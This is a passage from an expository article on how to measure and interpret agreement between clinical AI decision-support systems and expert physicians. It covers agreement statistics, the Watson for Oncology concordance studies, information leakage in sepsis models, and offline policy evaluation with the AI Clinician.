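The three physicians called a catheter unnecessary at very different rates (0.9%, 8.5% and 25.6%), which was the clearest sign that they disagreed. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting these rates along with several coefficients, because each coefficient misses something. They also advise against using the popular labels, under which any kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 counts as "fair". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch, who devised the labels, admitted they were arbitrary.

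### Ordered actions

Suppose the options for a patient are discharge, observation, a ward bed and intensive care. Confusing observation with a ward bed is a smaller mismatch than confusing discharge with intensive care, but ordinary kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With k ordered options, the linear and quadratic credits for a pair of choices i and j are

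linear: w = 1 − |i − j| / (k − 1)

quadratic: w = 1 − (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

The rest of the calculation is as before, with average credit in place of the share of exact matches:

κ_w = (average credit − credit expected by chance) / (1 − credit expected by chance)

On a five-point scale, two choices one step apart count as 0.75 agreement with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, participants and physical therapists rated how hard exercises were, and the same ratings gave an agreement of 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both when some disagreements matter more than others.

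Both sets of weights penalize too much care and too little care equally. If sending home someone who needs intensive care is much worse than the reverse, experts can write their own table of credits, as long as they do it before anyone sees the results.

### Ranked suggestions

Top-k agreement suits co-pilots that show a short list and leave the choice to the expert. It is the share of cases in which the expert's choice is among the system's first k suggestions. It can only rise as k grows, and three options picked at random from 10 would include the expert's choice 30% of the time. A reader therefore needs to know k, the number of options and the agreement on the first suggestion alone.

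A looser definition of a match can raise measured agreement. *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots* (Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system's reports on 21 skin cases with the versions physicians had approved. The leading diagnosis was the same in 15 cases, or 71%. Agreement was 100% when any overlap between the two lists of possible diagnoses counted as a match. The physicians had produced their versions by editing the system's reports, so neither figure measures agreement between independent judgements.

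When answers are free text, someone also has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to do this for diagnoses, and reported in *How to Evaluate Medical AI* that it was 98% accurate. But it missed 10% of the true matches, and 9% of the matches it declared were wrong. These figures imply that only about 10% of the pairs were true matches, so a program that always answered "different" would have been about 90% accurate. The paper also gives pelvic inflammatory disease and interstitial cystitis as an example of a match, although they are different conditions of different organs.

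### Doses and scores

For numbers, the usual method is to subtract the expert's value from the system's in each case, then take the mean of the differences, d, and their standard deviation, s. The limits of agreement are

d − 1.96s and d + 1.96s

If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between these limits. The limits are in the original units, so a physician can judge whether a difference of that size would harm a patient. Correlation can't replace them, because a system that always recommended twice the expert's dose would still correlate perfectly with the expert's doses.

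*MedSkillAudit* (Hou, Lao and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that reviews "skills", packages of instructions and code that AI agents use for medical research. The system and two experts each scored the quality of 75 skills from 0 to 100. On average, the system scored only 1.4 points below the mean of the two experts, but that was because high and low scores cancelled out. The limits of agreement ran from −29.0 to +26.2 (slightly wider if calculated from the paper's standard deviation of 14.8). The system rejects skills that score below 60 and passes those that score 85 or more as ready for use, so a difference within these limits could turn a rejection into the top grade.

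### The human benchmark

The 25% agreement on acting may be no worse than the agreement between human experts. In *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, the clinicians' average agreement was 25% on the presence of a finding and 97% on its absence, almost exactly the figures in the worked example. An agreement score means little unless we know how well experts agree with each other on the same cases, by the same measure.

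Researchers who don't measure how far experts agree with each other can easily mistake noise for an effect. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that giving AI agents skills for this kind of analysis raised two experts' ratings of their work by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, but the experts' ratings of the same piece of work differed by 0.67 points on average.

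MedSkillAudit shows how much the level of agreement depends on the choice of measure. The experts and the system scored each skill and also gave it one of four release grades, from "reject" to "production ready".

| | Expert and expert | System and consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Same grade | 37.3% | 29.3% |
| Within one grade | 74.7% | 82.7% |
| Weighted kappa, grades | 0.270 | 0.215 |
| Intraclass correlation, scores | 0.300 | 0.449 |

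The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the skills. The system did better than the experts on this measure and on agreement within one grade, but worse on exact agreement and weighted kappa. The paper's abstract gives the intraclass correlations but omits the two comparisons that favour the experts. None of these differences is very certain, because the sample has only 75 skills.

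The two columns also use different comparators. One compares the experts with each other, and the other compares the system with a consensus, which for the scores was the mean of the two experts. Averaging removes some of the experts' individual error. If each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, two experts will typically differ by 1.41σ. A system as error-prone as one expert will typically differ from the mean of the two by 1.22σ, which is 13% less.

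By the paper's figures, the root-mean-square difference between two experts' scores was about 18.6 points, and the difference between the system's scores and the experts' consensus was about 14.9, or 20% less. Most of the system's advantage on scores could therefore be due to a consensus being easier to agree with than an individual expert.

With two experts, it is fairer to compare the system with each separately and average the results. With three or more, researchers can leave out each expert in turn, form a consensus of the others, and compare both the system and the omitted expert with it. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) does this for three judges, using only the items on which the remaining two agree. That rule drops the most contested cases, so researchers who use it should report how many they dropped.

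One unusual expert can also lower the benchmark. Vanbelle and colleagues use a textbook-style example of five obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Pairs of obstetricians agree on 73% of traces on average. One obstetrician calls 60% of the traces abnormal, far more than most of the others. Without that person, the average rises to 88%. A system with 80% agreement would beat the 73% benchmark but fall well short of 88%.

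#### Relative agreement

Kopanichuk and colleagues build the benchmark into the score. They collected 360 medical dialogues, and seven resident physicians and several language models each gave three possible diagnoses for every one. The basic measure is a ratio:

relative agreement = average system–physician agreement / average physician–physician agreement

A value above 1 means the system agrees with the physicians more than the physicians agree with each other. The paper uses two versions of this measure. Relative recall (RRAD) counts a case as a match if any diagnosis on one list matches any diagnosis on the other. Relative precision (RPAD) uses the share of all possible pairs of diagnoses that match (two lists of three make nine pairs). The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 1.15 on the first diagnosis alone and 1.16 on relative recall with three diagnoses. Llama-405B scored 0.88 and 0.92.

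A "hardness" setting, H, makes the test more lenient. If A stands for the system's agreement with each physician and E for the agreement of each pair of physicians, the full formula is

[(1 − H) × max A + H × mean A] / [(1 − H) × min E + H × mean E]

At H = 1, this is the ratio of averages. At H = 0, it compares the system's best match with the worst match between any two physicians. Adding physicians to the panel can only raise the best match and lower the worst, so the H = 0 test gets easier to pass as the panel grows, which makes the H = 1 version safer to report.

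Even then, a system can score above 1 without being a better diagnostician than the experts. Suppose again that each expert has an 80% chance of giving the profession's usual answer to a question with two options. Two experts will agree 68% of the time. A system that always gives the usual answer will agree with each of them 80% of the time and score 1.18, only because its answers are more conventional than any one expert's.

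Kopanichuk and colleagues prefer their ratios to kappa, partly because kappa uses only the first diagnosis and counts closely related diagnoses as complete disagreements, which are fair complaints. They also object that kappa could not be used to distinguish DeepSeek-V3 from the physicians, because the model's kappas with the physicians overlapped completely with the physicians' kappas with each other. But the model may in fact have agreed with the physicians about as much as they agreed with each other.

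#### Experts who disagree with themselves

Experts don't always repeat their own decisions. Researchers can measure this by mixing some earlier cases into a later session, once the expert is unlikely to remember them. The result helps to show how much agreement is possible. If an expert choosing between two options gives their usual answer to each case 90% of the time, they will match their own earlier choice in 82% of cases. A system that always gave the expert's usual answer would match them 90% of the time, and no system could reliably do better.

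The system should also be checked for consistency between runs. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) ran their system 10 times on questions about patients with a blood cancer and averaged the scores. Its overall agreement with the expert consensus was 79.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points between runs.

The same study gives a good reason to examine disagreements as well as count them. In one run, the system made errors on 12.2% of the questions, and the experts had disagreed with each other on 13.6%. But a senior haematologist judged 33 of the system's 57 errors clinically significant, compared with 12 of the experts' 64 disagreements.

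### How certain the figures are

In the worked example, agreement on acting is calculated from the 70 cases in which at least one decider acted. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 25% figure would run from roughly 12% to 38%.

Decisions within one patient, race or shift are not independent. A co-pilot that misjudges a patient's condition in the morning will probably disagree with the physician again in the afternoon, for the same reason. If each episode contains m decisions, and ρ is the correlation between matches within an episode, then n decisions are worth only about

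n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 decisions from 20 races, 50 in each, a modest correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about 170. The margin of error around 94% raw agreement grows from 1.5 percentage points to 3.6.

The usual solution is to resample whole episodes, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. From the 20 races, draw 20 at random, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
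2. Keep every decision from each race drawn, and recalculate all the agreement figures.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. For each figure, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Çetin and Danış resampled whole patients 2,000 times, because each patient contributed 10 checklist decisions. Moll and colleagues resampled whole patients to test whether one system was better than another, but resampled individual questions to calculate the interval around each system's score. Those intervals are probably a little too narrow.

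To compare two systems, or a system with a human benchmark, one should calculate both figures on each resample and take the difference, since the same hard episodes affect both. The method becomes unreliable with only a handful of episodes, however many decisions they contain. It also doesn't account for the choice of experts. With three experts, the best one can do is show the results for each separately.

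### A minimum set of figures

A study of a co-pilot's agreement should report at least these:

- The numbers of decisions, episodes and experts, and how often the system and each expert chose each action.
- The full table of the expert's choices against the system's, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer.
- Raw agreement, next to the score of a system that always recommends the commonest action.
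- Agreement on each action that matters, especially the rare ones.
- Kappa, weighted if the actions have an order, with the weights stated. For ranked lists, top-1 and top-k agreement; for doses or scores, the mean difference and the limits of agreement.
- The same figures between experts, on the same cases and with the same comparator, and each expert's agreement with their own earlier choices if there was time to collect it.
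- A 95% interval for every figure, from resampling whole episodes.
- The number of disagreements that an expert, without knowing which choice was the system's, considered serious.

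## Inferring decision quality from agreement

To infer the quality of a co-pilot's advice from its agreement with experts, we need to know how often the experts are right and whether the co-pilot makes the same mistakes they do. Readers will probably conclude that the advice is good from a 93% agreement rate alone. The calculations below start with cases that have exactly one right answer, because the arithmetic is simplest for them.

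### What the disagreement rate allows

Let a be the system's accuracy, e the expert's accuracy, and d the share of cases in which they disagree. When both choose the same action, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases add equally to the two accuracies. Any difference has to come from the disagreements:

a − e = (share of cases only the system gets right) − (share only the expert gets right)

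Neither share can be larger than d, so

e − d ≤ a ≤ e + d

If an expert is right 80% of the time and the system disagrees with the expert in 5% of cases, the system is right between 75% and 85% of the time. Close agreement with a good expert is reassuring because it rules out a terrible system, but it also rules out a system much better than the expert. If they disagree in 20% of cases, the system's accuracy could be anything from 60% to 100%.

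Narrowing the range requires some knowledge of how the errors overlap. The simplest assumption is that they are independent, meaning that the expert's mistake on a case makes the system no more or less likely to err on it. With two options, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ae + (1 − a)(1 − e)

The table applies this to the expert who is right 80% of the time and adds three systems whose agreement doesn't depend on the assumption.

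| System | Accuracy | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert, errors included | 80% | 100% |
| Never errs | 100% | 80% |
| Repeats the expert's errors and adds as many of its own | 60% | 80% |
| Errs independently, less often than the expert | 90% | 74% |
| Errs independently, as often as the expert | 80% | 68% |

Agreement puts the copy first and can't distinguish the perfect system from the worst one in the table.

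If an expert is right 80% of the time and the system's errors are independent of the expert's, agreement rises by 0.6 percentage points for each percentage point of system accuracy (2e − 1, where e is the expert's accuracy). Even a perfectly accurate system would agree with the expert only 80% of the time, so any agreement above that level comes from shared errors. If a system agrees with this expert 93% of the time, both have chosen the same wrong answer in at least 13% of cases.

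Accidental agreement on a wrong answer is rarer when there are more options. Two independent deciders who are each right 80% of the time agree in 68% of cases when there are two options, and in 65% when there are five and wrong answers are spread evenly.

### Whether two deciders make the same mistakes

Real errors are seldom independent. Some cases are hard for everyone, and a policy trained on experts' decisions learns their mistakes too. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which tests whether two deciders err on the same cases more often than their accuracies predict. The researcher marks each decision right or wrong and finds c_obs, the share of cases in which both deciders are right or both are wrong. The share expected from independent errors, c_exp, is ae + (1 − a)(1 − e). Then

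error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

This is Cohen's kappa applied to "right" and "wrong" instead of to the actions. Zero means the errors overlap no more than the accuracies predict, and a negative value means the two tend to err on different cases. The system that copies the expert scores 1. Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on people and image-recognition networks that classified the same pictures. The networks' errors overlapped a good deal with each other's, but their overlap with people's errors was barely more than expected by chance.

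The 30 cancer cases in Krollmann and colleagues' study allow a rough example if we treat the German guidelines as the right answer. ChatGPT and the tumour board each matched the guidelines in 70% of cases, so independent errors would give a c_exp of 58%. Both matched or both failed to match in 22 of the 30 cases (73%), which gives an error consistency of 0.37. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.7.

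A low value is desirable in a co-pilot that is about as accurate as its user, because the co-pilot will often be right where the user is wrong. When the value is high, the two tend to make the same errors, so the co-pilot's agreement is weaker evidence that the user is right. Values are hard to compare across systems of different accuracy. A system that is right 90% of the time can't score above 0.62 with an expert who is right 80% of the time, because it makes too few errors to match all of the expert's.

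### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which hospitals began using in the mid-2010s, is the best-known co-pilot to have been marketed on its agreement with experts. Staff entered a cancer patient's details, and the system sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 STAT investigation published by Scientific American, reported that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson on the treatments they preferred, without data on which patients had lived longer. Watson therefore imitated one hospital, and its agreement with doctors elsewhere partly measured how closely their practice matched that hospital's.

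#### From 73% to 93%

In *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) compared Watson's advice with the decisions of the tumour board at the Manipal cancer centre in Bengaluru, India. The board had decided on treatment for 638 breast cancers between 2014 and 2016, and Watson advised on the same cases in 2016. At first the two agreed in 73% of cases. Treatments and guidelines had changed in the meantime, so the board did a second, blinded review of the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson. Agreement rose to 93%, the study's headline result.

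Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, pointed out that the board had reconsidered only the disagreements. No match could become a mismatch, so the score could only stay the same or rise. To get from 73% to 93%, about 127 of the 172 mismatches had to become matches. If the board had also reconsidered the matches and moved away from Watson's options in one in ten of them, the final figure would have been about 86%.

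Somashekhar and colleagues also defined a match generously, counting one whenever the board's choice was on Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" list. Coiera found that only 46% of the board's original choices were on the "recommended" list, and that the paper did not report how long the "for consideration" list was.

This matters because the accuracy bound requires a single recommendation per case. If Watson had made one recommendation per case and the board had disagreed with it 7% of the time, Watson's accuracy would have been within 7 percentage points of the board's. With a disagreement rate of 54%, the two accuracies could differ by up to 54 points.

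IBM had already announced an earlier version of the result, a rise in agreement from 73% to 90%, in *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*. The company took the rise as evidence that Watson had kept up with the science. Agreement was only 45% in metastatic cases, which IBM explained by saying that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that doctors had overridden sound advice because of patients' individual circumstances. Either explanation could be true, but no result could have counted against Watson if IBM took agreement as evidence that the system was up to date and disagreement as evidence that the doctors had special reasons.

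#### Lower figures elsewhere

Agreement varied widely between hospitals and cancers. IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson* reported 96% for lung cancer at Manipal and 49% for certain gastric cancers at a South Korean hospital. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a Korean study of colon cancer in which agreement was 48.9% by a strict definition and 65.8% by a looser one. Among patients aged 70 and over, it fell to about 20%.

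The looser definition accounted for much of Watson's good reputation. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled 1,738 cases from the seven studies with complete data. The doctors' choice was on Watson's "recommended" list in 55% of cases and on its "for consideration" list in another 29%.

Denmark's leading hospital, Rigshospitalet, tried Watson on 31 virtual patients. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) reports that about a third of the recommendations matched Danish practice, a third were somewhat similar and a third were completely different. The Danish oncologists blamed Watson's reliance on American guidelines and on American studies that they considered weak. The hospital did not buy the system.

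Some disagreements had little to do with medical judgement. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, found that Watson and the clinical team agreed in 54.5% of gastric cancer cases at a hospital in Qingdao, China. In 55 of the 107 disagreements, the patient had received a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson could not recommend. Adding that combination to its options would have raised agreement to 77.9%.

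Tian and colleagues also report the closest thing to evidence that following Watson helped. Patients whose treatment matched its advice survived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But the doctors had chosen each patient's treatment, and more of the patients whose treatment didn't match had stage IV cancer (37% versus 29%). Among stage IV patients, the difference in survival was not significant. The overall difference remained after adjusting for stage and two other features of the tumour, but this adjustment couldn't correct for any other reasons the doctors had for departing from standard treatment.

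#### The masked comparison in Thailand

*Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) describes a better test, which doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok ran with IBM. They paired the treatments patients had received in 2017 and 2018 with Watson's recommendations, which the treating doctors had not seen. Where the two differed, staff shuffled them, hid which was which, and asked a panel of the hospital's oncologists whether each was acceptable.

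| Panel's verdict | Treatment pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical, so not reviewed | 166 |
| Both acceptable and roughly equivalent | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the doctors' preferred | 14 |
| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the doctors' acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

A concordance study would have reported 53% agreement and counted the other 147 pairs against Watson. In 53 of those pairs, both treatments were acceptable. In 19, Watson's advice could have corrected an unacceptable choice. One of these 19 involved a 70-year-old with advanced lung cancer who had received only palliative radiation, although the panel thought chemotherapy was necessary.

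Still, when the panel found only one of the two treatments acceptable, it was the doctors' more than twice as often as Watson's. For a 75-year-old with stage II lung cancer, for example, the panel judged the chemotherapy Watson recommended too toxic. The comparison somewhat favored the doctors, because the panel came from their hospital and defined "acceptable" as complying with that hospital's practices. On the other hand, IBM funded the study and employed several of its authors.

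#### Whether concordance is evidence of benefit

Tupasela and Di Nucci argue that concordance is not evidence that a system benefits patients. If Watson and the doctors agree on the best treatment, the advice confirms what the doctors already knew. If they agree on a poor treatment, the doctors gain a false sense of security and the developers come to believe that the system works. If they disagree, following Watson would save lives if Watson is right and harm patients if the doctors are right. A concordance rate measures how often Watson and the doctors disagree, but not which of them is right when they do.

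The argument is sound about benefit. Since advice can improve a decision only by contradicting it, a system with 96% agreement could improve at most 4% of first choices. High agreement can still be evidence of safety if there is good independent reason to trust the doctors and each case has a single recommendation. Most Watson studies lacked at least the second condition.

Defenders could reply that the studies were only meant to test consistency with experts. Andrew Norden, then a senior executive at IBM Watson Health, told Business Insider, in *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors on the best way to treat cancer*, that concordance was not "the ultimate endpoint we're interested in", but that the company could get the data relatively quickly. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a Dutch feasibility study of Watson, likewise argues that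 one should check whether advice is right before testing whether doctors follow it, and that comparing it with expert judgement is a normal part of that check. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), all IBM employees, propose phases like those of drug trials, with trials of clinical outcomes coming third, after tests of accuracy and usability.

This is a fair defence of the studies but a poor one of how IBM used them, because a drug company has to finish its outcome trials before it sells the drug. By 2017 more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson, and IBM was citing concordance in its marketing. STAT found that IBM had completed no study of Watson's effect on doctors or patients. When its reporters asked whether a clinical trial should have come first, Norden compared Watson to parachutes, which nobody tests in randomised trials.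 The comparison is weak because Watson's advice would have looked wrong in a third of Danish test cases.

Researchers have applied the same measure to language models. Liu, Wang and He (2026), in *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, reviewed 29 publications and found 62 to 76% agreement with tumour boards. In one study of colon cancer, agreement was 70% when there were three treatment options and 91% when the same decisions were reduced to a choice between treating and observing. Liu and colleagues warn that agreement does not imply validity.

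### When better decisions lower agreement

In Go, a system that became better than human experts predicted their moves less often than a weaker system did. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a neural network of the same design trained to predict human moves. That network predicted about 54% of the moves in a set of professional games and AlphaGo Zero about 49%, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train.

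Agreement was still of some use here. AlphaGo Zero's agreement with professionals rose from almost nothing as it learned, and a larger, stronger version reached about 51%. Beginners play more like professionals as they improve, so agreement can track progress up to roughly the experts' level. Beyond that level it is a poor measure of strength, and a developer who had chosen between the two networks by agreement would have picked the weaker player. Many Go positions also have several good moves, which keeps agreement low even between excellent players.

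Medicine now has an example with known right answers. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reports a test, published in *Science*, in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests on simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time.

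A difference in accuracy also limits agreement. Two deciders whose accuracies are 47 points apart must disagree in at least 47% of cases, so MAI-DxO could not have agreed with these physicians more than 53% of the time. If they never gave the same wrong diagnosis, they could have agreed in at most 36% of cases. A system that agreed with the physicians 90% of the time would have scored far higher in a concordance study, but it could have been right in at most 46% of cases.

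These cases were unusually hard, and the physicians were generalists. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%, so they could have agreed on at most 67% of cases. A developer has less reason to want a system to agree with experts who do poorly on the chosen cases.

### When the record reveals what the expert thinks

A system can also agree with experts because its input contains traces of their opinion. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and perhaps starts antibiotics. Both actions enter the patient's record, and a model that reads the record can learn that patients with these entries often have sepsis. Its warning then matches a suspicion the doctor already had.

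The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* reports signs of this in the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool built into widely used hospital software. The university's researchers studied 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. They calculated how often the tool gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who did not. Random scores would do so 50% of the time.

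| Predictions included | Higher score for the patient with sepsis |
|---|---|
| From the whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Before the doctors acted, the tool was hardly better than chance. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because sepsis is also harder to detect early, when there are fewer symptoms to record. The reason matters little to the user, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before the doctor suspects sepsis.

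The same leakage can inflate agreement for any co-pilot that works from live records. By the end of a visit, for instance, the input to Penda's AI Consult includes the diagnosis that the clinician has just typed. To check for leakage, researchers can list every kind of entry that an expert's actions create, such as test orders, prescriptions, transfers and written impressions, then cut each record just before the first such entry and recalculate agreement. If some entries have no reliable times, researchers can instead remove them and rerun the system, though this is cruder. Either way, agreement based on the record before the expert acted shows what the system can add.

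### Adjudicating disagreements blind

Any difference in accuracy comes from the disagreements, so the next step is to find out who was right in them. Sometimes later events can show this. Otherwise other experts have to judge, and they should not know which choice was the system's. The Thai study is a good model with a few correctable faults.

1. Write down the question and the standard before anyone sees the cases. The standard should be the knowledge available when the expert decided. The Thai panel judged treatments from 2017 and 2018 by the practice of 2019, which Suwanvecho and colleagues think may partly explain why it rejected both options in 28 pairs.
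2. Recruit adjudicators who made none of the original decisions and preferably work somewhere else, so that local habit does not decide the result.
3. Have someone else rewrite both options in the same format and level of detail, label them with codes and shuffle them. A language model's long, tidy paragraph beside a doctor's abbreviations would give the game away.
4. Give the adjudicators everything the expert knew at the time, including facts that never reached the system, but leave out what happened afterwards.
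5. Ask each adjudicator to rate both options alone, as acceptable or not, and then to state any preference. Only after that should they discuss the cases on which they differ. "Cannot tell" should be an allowed answer.
6. Ask them to guess which option was the system's. If they guess right much more than half the time, the masking has failed.
7. Include a random sample of the cases in which the system and the expert agreed.

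The last step takes more of the adjudicators' time, but it is the only one that can reveal shared errors. Manipal's board never reconsidered its matches, and the Thai panel never saw the 166 identical treatments, some of which it might well have rejected. If adjudicators review 60 randomly chosen matches and find no errors, the rate of shared errors among all matches is probably below 5%.

With the verdicts in, the formula from the start of this section gives the difference between the system and the expert, with "acceptable" in place of "right". In the Thai study, only Watson's treatment was acceptable in 19 of 313 pairs, and only the doctors' in 47:

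(19 − 47) / 313 = −9 percentage points

The 95% interval for the difference is roughly −14 to −4 points, and probably a little too narrow, because some patients contributed more than one pair. Before the panel met, the 47% disagreement rate meant only that Watson could be up to 47 points better or worse than the doctors. The unreviewed matches don't affect the difference, because an identical treatment is acceptable or unacceptable for both sides, but they do affect the two totals. If every match was acceptable, Watson's treatments were acceptable in 76% of pairs and the doctors' in 85%. Both figures are too high if the panel would have rejected any of the matches.

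## Using outcome records to judge disagreements

A panel can only give an opinion about who was right. Hospital records show what happened to the patient, but only under the treatment the doctor chose, so a single record can't show whether the doctor or the co-pilot was right.

Comparing many patients can help, because doctors may give a particular drug to some patients and not to others in much the same condition. Offline evaluation uses these differences to estimate how a policy would have performed, based on records of other people's decisions. Severity can confound these estimates, since a treatment can appear to cause deaths when the sickest patients get the most of it.

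### Weighted importance sampling

A standard method of offline evaluation, weighted importance sampling, relies on patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. It gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual for their condition, because they have to stand in for more people. Researchers proceed as follows:

1. Divide each patient's record into steps of, say, four hours, and note the state s and the action a at each step.
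2. Estimate from all the records how often clinicians took each action in each state. Call this π_b(a|s).
3. Write down the probability that the policy under test would have taken the same action, π_e(a|s). A deterministic policy recommends exactly one action in each state, so this is either 1 or 0.
4. Divide the policy's probability by the clinicians' at each step, and multiply the ratios together to get the weight of patient i:

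   w_i = [π_e(a_1|s_1) / π_b(a_1|s_1)] × … × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

5. Average the patients' outcomes R_i, using these weights:

   V = (w_1 R_1 + … + w_N R_N) / (w_1 + … + w_N)

The unweighted version divides by the number of patients N in the last step. It is correct on average if the probabilities are correct, but a few huge weights can make any single estimate very inaccurate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried it on sepsis records. They scored outcomes from −100 to 100 and got estimates many orders of magnitude outside that range. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead keeps the estimate within the range but adds some bias.

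An invented example with a single decision shows the effect of the weights. Doctors give a drug to most severely ill patients and few mildly ill ones, and the drug helps only the severely ill.

| | Patients | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, untreated | 80 | 76 |
| Mild, treated | 20 | 19 |
| Severe, untreated | 20 | 8 |
| Severe, treated | 80 | 48 |

Under the doctors' care, 151 of the 200 patients survived, or 75.5%. Now take a policy of never treating anyone. It matches the care of the 100 untreated patients, and 84 of them survived, so at first it looks better than the doctors. But a mild patient had an 80% chance of going untreated and a severe patient only 20%, so their weights are 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.2 = 5. The estimate becomes

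(1.25 × 76 + 5 × 8) / (1.25 × 80 + 5 × 20) = 67.5%

which correctly puts the policy below the doctors.

The correction can fail in two ways. If the records don't show severity, every untreated patient gets the same weight and the estimate returns to 84%. If the doctors had treated all the severe patients, there would be no untreated severe patients to give extra weight to, and the estimate would be 95%, based only on mild cases.

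### How disagreement uses up the evidence

A deterministic policy gives a record no weight at all once the clinician has departed from the policy, even at a single step. If the two match with probability 0.8 at each step, independently, the share of 20-step records that match throughout is

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%

With 10,000 patients, the estimate would use about 115. Raising the match at each step to 0.95 would keep 36% of the records.

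Gottesman and colleagues found that the problem was as bad in practice. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in their test data carried any weight under the learned policy. Those patients' records were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients carried any weight.

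Unequal weights reduce the evidence further. The effective number of patients is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In the invented example, the 100 untreated patients provide only as much evidence as 64 equally weighted patients would.

Offline evaluation therefore works best for policies that mostly agree with clinicians, but these policies have the least to add. Gottesman and colleagues accept this limit and recommend testing modest departures from current practice, and policies that offer several reasonable actions, because more of the records will then match. They also advise researchers to always examine the weights before trusting the estimate.

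### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to show from records that a policy could beat doctors is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, recorded in the public MIMIC-III database. They divided the records into four-hour steps and used a clustering algorithm to sort patients' measurements into 750 states. The 25 actions were the combinations of five levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressors. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

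The researchers counted how often each action had led from one state to another, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times. From these counts they calculated the policy with the highest expected score. They did this 500 times with different clusterings, evaluated each policy on admissions held back from training, and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals, with death in hospital as the outcome.

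To stop single mismatches from removing whole records, they pretended that the policy would take its recommended action 99% of the time, with the other 1% split evenly among the 24 other actions. Every record then carries some weight, but each mismatch still makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, other things being equal.

The estimated value of the policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. On this scoring, 84.5 implies that no more than about 8% of patients would have died, while 16.4% actually did. Halving deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary, especially since, according to the paper, new treatments had uniformly failed to reduce them over the previous 10 to 15 years.

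The paper's other main claim was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the advice, and rose as doses moved away from it in either direction. The policy generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients received, and would have had them on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Actual doses were close to the recommended ones 58% of the time for vasopressors, but only 36% of the time for fluid. Records in which both matched for days at a time must have been rare, and probably came mostly from patients who needed little treatment.

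### Trying policies with no medical content

A simple check is to run the same evaluation on policies nobody would defend, such as giving random doses or never treating anyone. If these policies also score well, the scores reflect something other than medical skill.

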